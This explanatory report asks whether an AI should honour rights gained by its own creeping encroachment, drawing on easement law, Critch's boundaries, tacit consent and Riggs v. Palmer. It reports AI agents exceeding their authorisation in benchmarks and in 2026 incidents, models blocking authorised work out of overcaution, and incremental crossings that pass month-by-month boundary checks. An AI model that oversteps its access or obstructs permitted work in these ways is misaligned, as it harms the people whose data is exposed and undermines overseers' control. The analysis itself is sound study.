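# Whether an AI should honour rights gained by its own encroachment

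## The question and the notions it uses

In many legal systems, someone who uses or occupies another person's land for long enough, openly and without permission, can gain a right to it. Lawyers developed these rules for people, but artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act in the world can also cross people's boundaries, often in steps so small that nobody stops them, and some of what they gain may become a right. Should an AI system designed to respect boundaries treat such a right as settled if it, or another AI, gained the right by failing to respect one?

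Suppose a company runs delivery robots from a depot it owns in an English town. The robots reach the main road by cutting across the corner of a private yard, and because their routing software favours shorter trips, their path moves a little further into the yard each month. The householder never objects. According to HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 52*, official guidance for solicitors in England and Wales, a landowner can gain a right over a neighbour's land by using it for at least 20 years without force, secrecy or permission. After 20 years, the company could claim a right of way, and the householder could no longer lawfully shut the robots out.

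The slow creep complicates the company's claim. A right gained by long use covers only the ground that has been used for long enough, and the robots have used the strip they entered last month for only a month. Under a strict reading of the rule, the right would extend to new ground only twenty years after the robots first entered it, so a company whose path kept moving would never have a right to the whole of its current route. A tribunal might be less strict about a few inches.

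The same thing can happen outside property law. Suppose a firm asks an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can open files, send messages and take other actions) to reconcile the invoices in one folder. The agent's account can also open the next folder, which holds supplier contracts, and the agent reads them because they make the job easier. Nobody objects. A year later, an administrator uses the logs to update the firm's permissions and records the agent's reading of the contracts as "existing use", which the new access policy permits. The agent now has permission to read the contracts because it used to read them without permission.

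The agent did not have permission just because nothing blocked it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that an agent's ability to delete files does not give it permission to delete them. Older software relies on exact permission settings, whereas agents get much of their authority from instructions in ordinary language, which leave more room for doubt. In the folder example, the instruction limited what the agent was allowed to do, but the account settings did not enforce that limit. Zhang and colleagues tested four models, in 24 configurations, on 286 tasks where both an authorised and an unauthorised route were open. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

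That figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary office work, because every task is based on one of 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A smaller comparison in the same study may be more relevant here. On matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped about as often when the act did no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%). People are least likely to notice or care about harmless overstepping, so it is the most likely to continue until someone writes it into a policy. Models can also be too cautious. *DelegationBench* (2026) notes that the benchmark counts only overreach, and cites another study in which models that judged proposed actions held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. An AI that refused to rely on any permission with a doubtful origin could obstruct authorised work in the same way.

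### Boundaries, encroachments and entitlements

In this report, a *boundary* is a line around a person, group or thing that others may not cross without the holder's consent or some other justification. A firefighter, for example, may run through the yard to reach a burning house. An *encroachment* is a crossing without permission. The encroachments that matter here mostly happen in small, repeated steps. An *entitlement* is a right, a permission or an immunity that others are bound to respect. The right of way and the entry in the access policy are both entitlements, but the right of way is much stronger because the householder cannot cancel it, while the firm can delete the entry at any time.

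English law has two main ways for someone who uses land without permission to gain a right over it. One is *adverse possession*, which means gaining title (ownership) by possessing land without permission for a period fixed by law. According to HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 4*, a squatter must show that they physically control the land, that they intend to possess it and keep others out, including the owner, and that the owner has not consented. If the land is registered, the squatter can apply to become its owner after 10 years. The Registry then notifies the registered owner, who can oppose the application and will usually defeat it. However, a squatter who stays another two years can in most cases apply again and succeed even if the owner objects. Owners of unregistered land have less protection. According to the Registry's *Practice guide 5*, long possession of such land gives the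 squatter a title, and the Limitation Act 1980 extinguishes the old one.

The robots' path through the yard can produce a *prescriptive easement*, which is a right to use another's land, for example as a path, gained by long use without permission. The householder would still own the corner but would have to let the robots cross it. Passing through the yard does not amount to possessing it, and HM Land Registry treats use for access as too ambiguous to prove an intention to possess. Adverse possession would be much easier to see if the company fenced off the corner and put a charging dock there.

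An easement of this kind belongs to a piece of land and passes with it. The company can therefore gain one only because it owns the depot, and a buyer of the depot would also get the right of way. English courts presume that an owner of the yard once lawfully granted the right, even where everybody knows that no owner did. One version of the doctrine also presumes use since 1189. The householder can defeat that version by showing that the use cannot be that old, which should not be difficult with delivery robots. The company would therefore turn to one of the two other versions, which rest on a supposed modern grant that has since been lost or on the Prescription Act 1832.

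### Where a line is and how it got there

An AI meant to respect boundaries must first identify them. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has tried to define boundaries precisely enough for a machine to do this. His examples include skin, cell membranes, fences around yards, firewalls around computer networks and national borders. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022), the technical part of his account, defines a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

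Critch assumes that the world is a Markov chain, in which the complete state of the world at one moment determines the probability of each possible next state, and the past affects the future only through the present. He divides the world into the inside of a living system, its surroundings, and the boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part, through which the surroundings act on the inside, and an active part, through which the inside acts on the surroundings. For a household, what the family sees from the window belongs to the passive part, and locking the gate belongs to the active part. A Markov blanket is a layer between two sides that influence each other only through it. Critch's boundary is a "directed" Markov blanket because it has separate channels in and out, and an "approximate" one because real fences and membranes leak.

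Critch measures the leak. *Infiltration* is the information that the surroundings carry about the system's next state over and above what the system's own present state already carries. Write V for the inside, A and P for the active and passive parts of the boundary, E for the surroundings, and a prime for the next moment. Infiltration at each step is then the conditional mutual information

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

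which Critch adds up over time by taking an average, say, or a maximum. It is zero when the surroundings affect the inside only through what the system perceives. *Exfiltration* is the corresponding leak outwards. One more condition completes the definition: the inside and the boundary together must carry out some process of decision that keeps the whole arrangement going.

A leak across a boundary does not have to violate it. Critch imagines two single-celled creatures, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's own decision process running, and that process decides to open the membrane, then what crosses Bailey's boundary does not violate it. This gives a rough test of consent for a single crossing. It is less clear how to apply the test to the householder, who may have seen the robots and not objected, or may never have noticed them.

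Suppose that after twenty years the householder plants a hedge along the inner edge of the robots' path. Critch's conditions hold at the hedge, because the household's inside ends there, the robots pass beyond it, little leaks through, and the family goes on making decisions that keep it in place. They would hold equally well if the householder had sold the strip to the company for a fair price instead of losing it to twenty years of creeping, since the definition depends only on present conditions.

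An AI could often work out what happened from the deeds, photographs and memories that are part of the present state of the world, but nothing in the definition requires it to use them for this purpose. Measuring infiltration over the whole twenty years against the old edge of the yard would count every run of the robots, but somebody would first have to choose the old edge as the baseline, and that choice is a separate question. These are not faults in Critch's work, which aims to define boundaries for use in AI safety, not to settle who is entitled to what. His boundaries are facts about cause and effect, while the word as defined above concerns what others may do. An unfenced yard has a legal edge but hardly any causal one, which is partly why the robots got in.

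The gap matters because some researchers want to build safety rules on boundaries. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a 2023 survey of such work, quotes a plan by the researcher known as Davidad to confine very capable systems to limited tasks and accept only plans that verifiably meet certain safety criteria. One criterion is that a plan does not violate the natural boundaries of humans. A modest version of that check on the robots' routes might tolerate small leaks, since real boundaries are approximate, and estimate afresh each month where the household ends. Each month's step would be small enough to pass, and the next check would start from the new line, so a system could pass every check and still take the corner of the yard.

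### Three ways to honour a right

"Honouring" a right gained by encroachment can mean three things, and people who disagree about whether an AI should do it may be using the word in different senses.

*Claiming* the right is the most active of these. The company, perhaps with an AI drafting the papers, applies to register its right of way. HM Land Registry asks for a signed statement setting out 20 years of use, and the robots' route logs would presumably be the best evidence for it. The Registry notifies the owner of the yard, who may object. If the objection has some substance and the two sides cannot agree, the dispute goes to a tribunal. In the office, an agent would claim its permission by citing the new policy when someone questioned its reading, or by asking for the same access on the next system.

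*Relying* on the right requires no paperwork, because a prescriptive easement can exist without being registered. The company can rely on it by saying nothing and letting the robots keep crossing the yard. A route planner relies on the right when it marks the corner of the yard as open ground on the basis that crossing it is now lawful, and so does the agent that keeps opening the contracts folder.

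The last notion is *not reopening* the matter when someone else holds the right. Suppose the householder moves away and the new owner asks an AI assistant to redesign the garden. The assistant honours the robots' path if it plans the flowerbeds around it. It reopens the matter if it finds old photographs, concludes that the company got the path by trespass, and puts a wall across the path.

Plenty of people would think it shabby to claim a right of this sort against a neighbour, but would also think it quite wrong to undo other people's rights on the same ground. The own-wrong principle, that no one may profit from their own wrong, applies directly to claiming and relying, where the encroacher or its owner gains. It applies much less to the garden assistant, which did nothing wrong and gains nothing. If the company declines to claim its path, it bears the loss itself, through longer deliveries,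 whereas if an assistant reopens somebody else's right, the loss falls on a party that may have built its business on that right.

### Who holds the right

Under present law an AI generally cannot gain a right for itself, although this report has so far spoken as if it could. Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems by default have neither legal rights nor legal duties, and belong to the companies that make them. Any right the robots' conduct produces goes to the *deployer*, the person or company that runs the AI. In the yard example, the deployer gains the right as owner of the depot. The nearest parallel in the English guidance is a tenant who uses a path for twenty years. The tenant's use can create the easement, but the easement attaches to the landlord's freehold. The guidance does not mention robots, but it would be surprising if a court treated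 a company's machines as further removed from the company than its tenants are.

An AI that refuses to use such a right therefore does so on behalf of its deployer. If the robots' software declined to use the corner of the yard after the twenty years were up because of a scruple about its own past conduct, the loss would fall on the company, which lawfully held the right and might well want to use it.

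In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), the law professor Frank Fagan proposes rules for who should own what when a machine is more independent than a delivery robot. His main example is a company whose AI, under a general instruction to make a profit, creates a second business without the company's knowledge. Fagan would give that business and its earnings to the company by *accession*, the old doctrine under which the owner of a cow owns its calf. He would also be willing to hold the company liable for what the AI did. Where nobody can trace an AI to its maker, he prefers *first possession*, under which the AI goes to whoever first gains working control of its code, with public or charitable bounties if the AI is worth too little to attract anyone. He notes that the law currently requires human beings at the top of every chain of ownership.

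Fagan argues on economic grounds that a clear owner invests, pays taxes and is liable for damage, and that a company would put less into building an AI if it could not keep what the AI produced. In the robots' case, this explains why the company rather than the software should hold the path, but not whether anyone should hold it. Awkwardly, accession also lets a company collect whatever its AI gains by taking small liberties, without having ordered any of them.

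Some writers want AIs to own property. Salib and Goldstein propose that future systems that can pursue long-term plans at a human level should be able to make contracts, own things and sue when they are wronged. Their argument is about safety and does not depend on machines being conscious. If people can switch off or reprogram an AI whenever its aims differ from theirs, and the AI knows this, each side has reason to attack first. Enforceable contracts would let the two sides trade repeatedly, which would be worth more to both than fighting. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, makes a related case in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He would give property rights only to AIs whose desires persist across contexts, which he thinks rules out current models. He also drops the assumption that AIs will keep wanting human labour. He argues that they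 would still leave human property alone, because an AI that helped to expropriate the economically useless would have to expect the same treatment once better AIs had made it useless too.

Neither proposal is law. If either became law, an AI could own the depot, and it would then be both the party that encroached and the party that gained. Assadi's argument also relies heavily on a reluctance to disturb what others hold, which is honouring in the sense of not reopening. The interview's main examples, such as the other American states seizing the property of Alaskans, give little help in deciding whether that reluctance should cover holdings that began as encroachments.

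### Crossings in 2026

The question is practical as well as legal, because in 2026 many AI agents went beyond what people had given them. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, mentions agents that, during training or evaluation, entered an Australian Medicare statistics service and altered a third party's database. In October CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, announced that AI models had exceeded the authorisation for their tasks and reached business records in live Indian systems. The Indian Express (2026), in *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, reported that none of the affected organisations had noticed, and that the AI developers found the intrusions in their own reviews and disclosed them. ITPro (2026), in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, described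 monitoring as lacking in all the documented cases. No sensible rule would treat these organisations' silence as acceptance, because they did not know about the intrusions. The householder's silence is different if the robots passed the window every day for twenty years.

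## What it shows when no one objects to a crossing

The householder said nothing during the twenty years that the robots passed the window. The company can hardly argue in court that this silence was consent, because permission would defeat its claim to an easement. It has to maintain that the householder put up with the robots without ever agreeing to them. If the householder did consent, the company did nothing wrong, and the question of whether it may keep what it gained does not arise. But an AI that relied on the easement would contradict itself if it also insisted that the householder had consented all along.

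### What a silence can mean

In the simplest case, no one objects because no one knows about the crossing. A householder who works nights and never sees the robots has made no decision about them, and the same is true of a firm where nobody reads the access logs for the contracts folder, so the boundary stays where it was. English law is harder on inattentive owners, because open use can count against them even if they never looked. Courts have separate rules for wrongdoers who conceal what they do.

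Some people know about a crossing but have no effective way to object. The householder might shout at the robots, which do not stop, and then write to a company address that nobody monitors. In the office, a junior buyer may realise that the agent is reading her notes on suppliers but have no standing to question a tool her director chose. Their silence does not remove the boundary either, and if the crosser is the reason they cannot object, it should not cite their silence at all.

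Indifference looks more promising for the company. If the householder sees the robots every day and does not care, the crossings do little harm, and few people would blame the company much for them. But indifference is a state of mind, and the householder has not given anything up by not caring. It may end when there is a toddler playing on the grass, and it does not bind whoever buys the house. In the case of the folder, an IT manager may not mind the agent reading the contracts, but they contain the suppliers' prices as well as the firm's own, and the suppliers have not shown that they don't mind.

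Acquiescence, which means knowing of a crossing and being able to object but not doing so, is the kind of toleration people argue about. In the terms of Critch's account of boundaries, the household's own decision process took in the information and left the boundary open, which is closer to consent than ignorance is. It is still not consent, because people may stay silent to keep the peace with a neighbour or because they plan to deal with the matter later. But acquiescence can affect what would be fair afterwards. If the householder watches for a month while the company builds a ramp up to the edge of the yard, and complains only when the ramp is finished, the company has a grievance that it would not have if the householder had known nothing. That might justify giving the company time to find another route, but it falls far short of justifying a permanent right over the yard.

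A householder who says "use the corner for now, if you like" allows the crossing but keeps the boundary where it is. While the permission lasts, the robots' runs are not encroachments, and for the same reason they earn no easement. The householder can withdraw the permission at any time. It covers only the strip that the householder had in mind, and a path that extends past that strip becomes an encroachment again. In the office, an administrator might let the agent read the contracts until the end of the quarter. Revocable permission is a kind of consent, but only consent to a lasting right, such as a sale of the strip, permanently changes the householder's position.

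The access policy lists the agent's reading of the contracts as "existing use". The administrator gave this permission expressly and in writing, but assumed that somebody had once approved whatever the agent was already doing, and nobody had. The permission is valid until the firm revokes it, but it is poor evidence that anyone at the firm wanted the agent to read the contracts.

Twenty years of silence can have several causes, though to the company they all look like the same lack of complaint. The householder may fail to notice the robots for three years, notice them but not care for six, then fall ill, and finally sell to someone who dislikes them but assumes the company has a right to be there.

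### When silence counts as consent

Silence is sometimes consent. Teaching notes from Pomona College give the example of someone who says to a group, "so we're agreed that we will meet back here next Tuesday". If no one objects, the speaker can fairly be annoyed when no one turns up. According to the notes, silence works as consent here because everyone knew how the speaker would understand it and knew how to disagree.

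John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, based political authority on consent. As Essential Scholars (2022) recounts, he acknowledged that relatively few subjects had ever expressly consented to their government, so he argued that most had consented tacitly, by such acts as using the roads. Essential Scholars warns that with arguments of this kind there is always a danger that someone will treat the mere lack of express consent as evidence of tacit consent. The notes from Pomona College object that few road users think they are expressing anything, and that people have no reasonable way to withhold consent if using a road or going to a shop already gives it.

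The company's position is weaker than Locke's. Locke's road users choose to travel on the road and benefit from it. In the yard, the robots do the travelling, and the householder who is supposed to have consented neither acts nor benefits.

IAPSS's *Tacit consent individual will and political obligation* discusses a 1976 essay in which the philosopher A. John Simmons set out conditions for tacit consent. The person must know that the situation calls for consent and how to object. There must be a definite period for objections, and it must be clear when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy and must not have extremely harmful consequences for the objector. For example, a chair can meet all these conditions in ten seconds when asking whether anyone minds moving a meeting.

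Even if the householder sees every robot cross the yard, almost all the conditions for treating silence as consent are unmet. Nobody has asked the householder a question that silence could answer. There is a deadline of sorts, since the company can claim its right after twenty years, but probably few householders know the rule, and the company has no reason to mention it. Objecting may be easy enough if the company answers its letters. The householder's silence could therefore meet the condition that objecting be easy and still not be consent, because no one had given it that meaning.

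Simmons also offered an explanation for why people see tacit consent where there is none. According to the notes in *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, he thought earlier writers had confused giving a sign of consent with behaviour that merely "implies" it, such as conduct suggesting that a person would agree if asked. He also thought they had confused consent as an attitude with consent as something a person does at a particular time. A householder who waves at the robots probably has a friendly attitude to them. The householder might have granted the company a right of way for free, or for £500 a year, but the company never asked.

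Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, answers Simmons's strict view by reading Locke as a lawyer might. He takes tacit consent to be a reasonable presumption that a person actually consents, which contrary evidence can rebut. An AI might find this version attractive because it could keep working until somebody objects.

Whether the presumption is reasonable depends on how often people who mind would speak up. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, a month of silence changes the odds that the householder accepts the robots as follows:

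odds after = odds before × P(silence | accepts) ÷ P(silence | minds).

Someone who accepts the robots stays silent, so the top of the fraction is about 1. If nine in ten people who minded would complain within the month, the bottom is 0.1, and a month of silence multiplies the odds of acceptance by ten. That complaint rate might be realistic if the company drove lorries through the yard. For a robot that has moved a few inches, perhaps only two in a hundred would complain. The bottom is then 0.98, and a month of silence multiplies the odds by only 1.02.

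The evidence from each month of silence can be multiplied only if every month gives the householder a fresh chance to complain, independent of the last. If so, a factor of 1/0.98 each month comes to about 128 over 240 months, which would be strong evidence. But a householder who cannot see the path from the house will miss the crossing in month 240 for the same reason as in month 1, and one who decided early that a few inches were not worth a quarrel is unlikely to reconsider every month. In both cases, the later months add almost no evidence. Even a factor of 128 would be evidence only about the householder's attitude, which Simmons would not count as consent.

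### Crossings too quick and too small to contest

AI systems can make these conditions harder to meet in several ways, one of which is by acting too fast for people to object. A person snooping through a filing cabinet takes all afternoon, and a colleague may walk in. An agent can open three hundred contracts before anyone has looked at the first line of the log. Any objection then comes after the agent has finished reading, so silence during those few minutes shows only that nobody was quick enough to object.

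A pattern of crossings is harder to notice when it is spread across many people. If the agent works from forty employees' accounts and opens one extra folder in each, every employee might notice one small oddity while nobody sees that the agent habitually opens whatever it can reach.

When an encroachment grows in small steps, each step can do less harm than objecting to it would cost. If each month's shift in the path costs the householder 50p in trodden grass and irritation, and complaining takes an evening worth £30, no single shift is worth contesting. But after twenty years the 240 shifts have cost £120, even if each did its damage only once. A householder who could foresee this would complain in the first month. Someone who sees a robot at the edge of the lawn can't tell that it will be in the flowerbed ten years later, whereas the company can see the trend in its own route logs. Consent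 therefore requires knowing the direction in which things are moving, and usually only the encroacher knows it. A low chance of objection also creates an incentive to encroach.

A further difficulty is that people may not notice wrongdoing that grows slowly. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports four laboratory studies of this. In one, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve an estimate of the amount. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid better, but the computer checked one decision in ten and took $5 from anyone who had approved an estimate more than 10% out. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, they climbed by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same figure. In the last six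 rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, participants who had seen the slow climb approved 52% of them, against 24% for those who had seen the jump.

Another of the studies tested whether the slow climb had changed what people believed. After twelve rounds of approving or rejecting, 74 participants estimated the money in the jar themselves and earned something only if they came within 10% of the true amount. The average estimate was $11.14 among those who had seen the slow climb and $10.23 among those who had seen the jump.

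These results would suit the present argument well, but nobody should rely on them. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors describe where the data in their joint papers came from. He said that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it had not confirmed the original results, and that he never had access to the raw data. One failed replication does not settle whether people are good at noticing slow change, but the argument from the burden of objecting does not depend on the answer, since it applies even to a householder who notices every inch.

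### What people do when an agent asks

The obvious remedy is for the AI to ask. A letter through the householder's door, or a message to whoever owns the contracts folder, would satisfy most of Simmons's conditions. An AI can write one with almost no effort, so it has less excuse than a busy human neighbour for treating silence as consent. But if the AI asks too often, people may stop considering the questions.

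Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes some evidence on how approval habits change. The company analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some of them with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

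The study also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. This suggests that experienced users hadn't simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that users move from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

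When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%, followed by the agent being slow, hanging or "excessive", at 17%. Overstepping was not a separate category among the common causes. Users who watch closely for bugs may not be watching for an agent that opens folders it wasn't meant to open. The study also covers only one company's product, and users who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session. That would raise the approval rate among the remaining users even if none of them had changed their habits.

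People also supervise agents less on complex tasks, where supervision would be most useful. On Anthropic's general programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, so a late objection can often still help, although an agent that has read a contract and disclosed the price cannot undo the disclosure.

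In the terms used above, automatic approval is a revocable permission that the user gives in advance and in general terms. An agent that acts within the scope of that permission does not encroach, but the scope can be hard to work out. Someone who turns on automatic approval while repairing a website has presumably not thought about the tax records in the next directory. If an agent took several hundred sessions without trouble as permission to open those records, it would make the mistake that Essential Scholars warns of in Locke's followers.

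An explicit "yes" is better evidence than silence, but it loses value in the same way. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites an approval rate of 93% for the permissions that agents request. The rate could be that high because agents ask only for sensible things or because users click "yes" without reading. If people would approve a request they did not want almost as readily as one they did, their approval is weak evidence that they wanted it, just as a householder's silence about a few inches of lawn is weak evidence of consent. An AI should therefore ask seldom, about the crossings that matter, and state where the path is heading as well as where it is today.

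### Expectations that the intruder has shaped

General toleration can suggest what one person wants, but for some rights it can also change how far the right extends. The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and since *Katz v. United States* (1967) the courts have asked whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Many judges and scholars have considered this test circular. People's expectations depend partly on what the authorities do and the courts allow, so the authorities could shrink the right by intruding until no one expected anything better. In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, the law professors Kugler and Strahilevitz describe, and then dispute, the worry that a strategic government could do this just by moving in small steps and publicising what it was doing.

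The same could happen with AI agents. If agents routinely read whatever their accounts can open, people will learn to expect it. A firm that complained about the contracts folder might then hear that no reasonable business assumes its agents stay in the folder they are working on.

The Supreme Court answered the worry in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), where police had recorded the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from home. In footnote 5, the Court imagined the government announcing on national television that officers would now enter homes without warrants, after which people might stop expecting privacy there. The Court wrote that expectations "conditioned" by influences alien to established Fourth Amendment freedoms could play no meaningful role in determining what the Amendment protects. Judges would instead have to ask what privacy people ought to have. The footnote was an aside in a case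 that the suspect lost.

Kugler and Strahilevitz tested whether expectations follow the law, as the worry assumes. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed four samples of 700 to 1,399 Americans, two weeks before the ruling, one week after it, and one and two years later. They asked whether a person under arrest would reasonably expect the police to carry out each of eight phone searches, and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning that people expect more privacy. They also asked about searches that *Riley* did not address, including switching on a laptop's webcam remotely and using facial recognition at a sports event.

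| Time of survey | Phone searches | Laptop webcam | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before *Riley* | 2.79 | 4.03 | 2.67 |
| One week after | 3.00 | 4.02 | 2.69 |
| One year after | 2.74 | 3.87 | 2.56 |
| Two years after | 2.78 | 3.75 | 2.47 |

Expectations of privacy in phones rose slightly after the ruling but had returned to their earlier level a year later. The rise came entirely from the 40% of respondents who reported having heard of the decision. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that popular expectations resist change and that the circle, in which rulings shape the expectations that later rulings rely on, is a myth.

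This is persuasive evidence about a single court ruling, but much weaker evidence about slow encroachment. *Riley* gave people more privacy, and they heard the news once, whereas the worry is about a government that strategically takes privacy away and reminds people of it every day. The other two columns of the table are more troubling, because expectations about webcams and facial recognition fell over the two years and did not recover. Kugler and Strahilevitz note that the timing rules out *Riley* as the cause. The cause may have been something slower, such as news about surveillance or growing familiarity with the technology, but we cannot tell from the surveys.

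Neither the Court nor Kugler and Strahilevitz were writing about AI, and the footnote limits the state, not private companies. But its reasoning closely fits the case of the contracts folder. Suppose the agent defends reading the contracts by saying that nobody at the firm expects them to be closed to it. That may well be true, but only because the agent has been reading them for a year. An AI that followed the footnote would disregard that expectation and go back to what its instructions allowed. The Court's wording is also broad enough to cover expectations weakened by someone other than the party now relying on them, so the agent could not defend itself by pointing out that a different agent had got everyone used to the access.

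Experience can also change people's minds for good reasons, so an AI that ignored every expectation formed since it arrived would be ignoring what people now want. The householder may have feared noise and broken flowerpots, found the robots quiet and careful, and come to like having them about. In that case the householder has learned something about the crossing itself, whereas the television audience in the Court's example learned only that the officers would come in whatever anyone thought. As a rough test, an AI could ask whether people stopped minding because of what the crossing turned out to be like, or because they no longer expected to be able to prevent it.

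The footnote helps less where there was never a settled expectation to return to. The Court could rely on well-recognised freedoms, and privacy at home is among the oldest of them. The title plan is a reference point for the yard, and the original instruction is one for the folder. There is no such reference point for an agent that sits in on video calls and notes who seemed bored, because the first such agents are shaping the expectations by which people will judge later ones. The footnote also cannot help the householder against the easement, which depends on twenty years of use rather than on anyone's expectations.

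## The principle that no one may profit from their own wrong

The householder can object to the easement on simpler grounds than consent, because the company got its right by trespassing. The legal maxim that no one may profit from their own wrong expresses this objection in general form. The most famous decision to rely on it is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 inheritance case from New York's highest court.

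### Riggs v. Palmer

Francis Palmer, a farmer, made a will in 1880 that left small legacies to his two daughters and the rest of his estate to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him. According to the court's account, reproduced in City Tech OpenLab's *Riggs v. Palmer* (2024), Elmer knew about the will and knew his grandfather might change it. In 1882, aged sixteen, he poisoned Francis to prevent that and get the property sooner.

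Meyer's history of the case, *The Great Murdering-Heir Case* (2024), describes what followed. A jury convicted Elmer of second-degree murder. The usual sentence was life in prison, but the judge sent him to a new reformatory, which paroled him in 1886. His aunts sued to keep him from getting the farm, but the will was valid and no New York statute expressly stopped murderers from inheriting from their victims. A referee ruled for Elmer, as did a three-judge panel of the New York Supreme Court in *Preston v. Palmer*. The panel suggested that the case might prompt lawmakers to bar such inheritances, but held that judges could not. The Court of Appeals disagreed and gave the aunts the farm. Meyer counts five judges for the aunts and two for Elmer, although the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Back to Principles* (2025), gives the vote as three to two.

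Judge Robert Earl, who wrote for the majority, conceded that the statutes, read literally, gave the property to the murderer. In the extracts in the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, he argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so a judge should imagine asking the lawmaker whether he meant the statute to cover this one. No reasonable lawmaker, in Earl's view, would have meant the law of wills to reward a man for killing the person who made the will. Earl also held that all laws and contracts are subject to fundamental maxims that nobody may profit by their own fraud, take advantage of their own wrong, found a claim on their own iniquity or acquire property by their own crime. He denied that he was punishing Elmer, saying the decision took away nothing that Elmer already owned.

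Judge Gray, dissenting, would have liked to follow his conscience but thought that the statutes did not allow it. The legislature had specified exactly how people may make, alter and revoke their wills, and he thought the aunts were asking the court to write a new will for a dead man, who might not have wanted them to have the farm. Gray also thought that the law had already punished Elmer for the murder, and that taking his legacy as well would add a penalty that no legislature had authorised.

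Earl's argument about the imaginary lawmaker does not help the householder. If asked, the Parliament that passed the Prescription Act 1832 could hardly have said it meant to exclude people who used a neighbour's land without permission, because permission defeats the claim. A murderer claiming under a will is a rare case, whereas the law on long use exists largely for people in the company's position. The householder is left with only the maxims, and it is an open question how much force they have against a law that plainly allows such claims.

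### A reason that can be outweighed

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used *Riggs* in his 1967 article "The Model of Rules" to attack the view, which he associated with H. L. A. Hart, that law is a system of rules that people can identify by their official source. For Dworkin, a rule applies in an all-or-nothing way. If a valid rule requires three witnesses to a will, a will with two is invalid and there is nothing to weigh. A principle has more or less weight, and counts in favour of a result without dictating it. It can lose to other considerations in one case and still be a principle. Benjamin Cardozo, later a Supreme Court justice, had described *Riggs* in similar terms in 1921. Silverman (1986), in *Dualistic Legal Phenomena and the Limitations of Positivism*, quotes him as saying that conflicting principles were "in competition for the mastery".

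Dworkin wrote that the law often lets people profit from their wrongs, and that "the most notorious case is adverse possession", in which someone who trespasses on a neighbour's land for long enough gains a right to cross it. In the terms used here that right is a prescriptive easement, so his example is nearly the same as the robots' path. He also gave the example of a man who breaks his contract to take a better-paid job. The man may owe his old employer damages, but he usually keeps the new salary.

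Dworkin called these cases counter-instances rather than exceptions. An exception belongs to the full statement of a rule. If a park bans vehicles but admits ambulances, a statement of the ban that leaves out ambulances is inaccurate. In principle, one could list all of a rule's exceptions. Dworkin thought that no list could complete the own-wrong principle in this way, because it would have to cover both the cases in which an institution has already let a wrongdoer keep the gain and countless imaginary cases in which we know the principle would not prevail. A longer list might give us a better sense of the principle's weight, but it would not improve the statement of the principle.

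The distinction matters in practice to an AI. If easements by long use were an exception to the own-wrong principle, the principle would not apply to the robots' path, just as the park's ban does not apply to ambulances. If they are a counter-instance, the company's trespass is still a reason against its keeping the path, but other considerations outweigh it in court. Dworkin was writing about judges, who must give the company its easement if it proves its case. The law leaves other decisions to the company and an AI acting for it, such as whether to apply at all, and the principle can still count in those decisions.

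Endicott (2001), in *Are there any Rules?*, doubts that Dworkin's contrast between rules and principles leaves the law with any rules. In chess, a player who moves a bishop sideways has not made a move, however desperate the position. But a driver who goes through a red light to make way for an ambulance might well persuade an English magistrate that he had not broken the law, even if no lawmaker had written that exemption. Nearly every legal standard is more like the traffic rule than the chess rule. So Endicott argues that if the court decided *Riggs* correctly, Dworkin's theory implies that there was never a rule, in Dworkin's strict sense, that the person named in a will gets the legacy. Hart preferred to say that there was a rule and that a principle outweighed it, which would mean that rules have weight too.

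On either account, it would be a mistake to build an AI that treats the rule "twenty years of use gives a right" as beyond question and the own-wrong principle as only a tie-breaker. Suppose the householder had complained by letter every year and someone at the company had arranged for the letters to disappear. A court would very probably find a way to refuse the easement, even if the logs showed twenty years of use.

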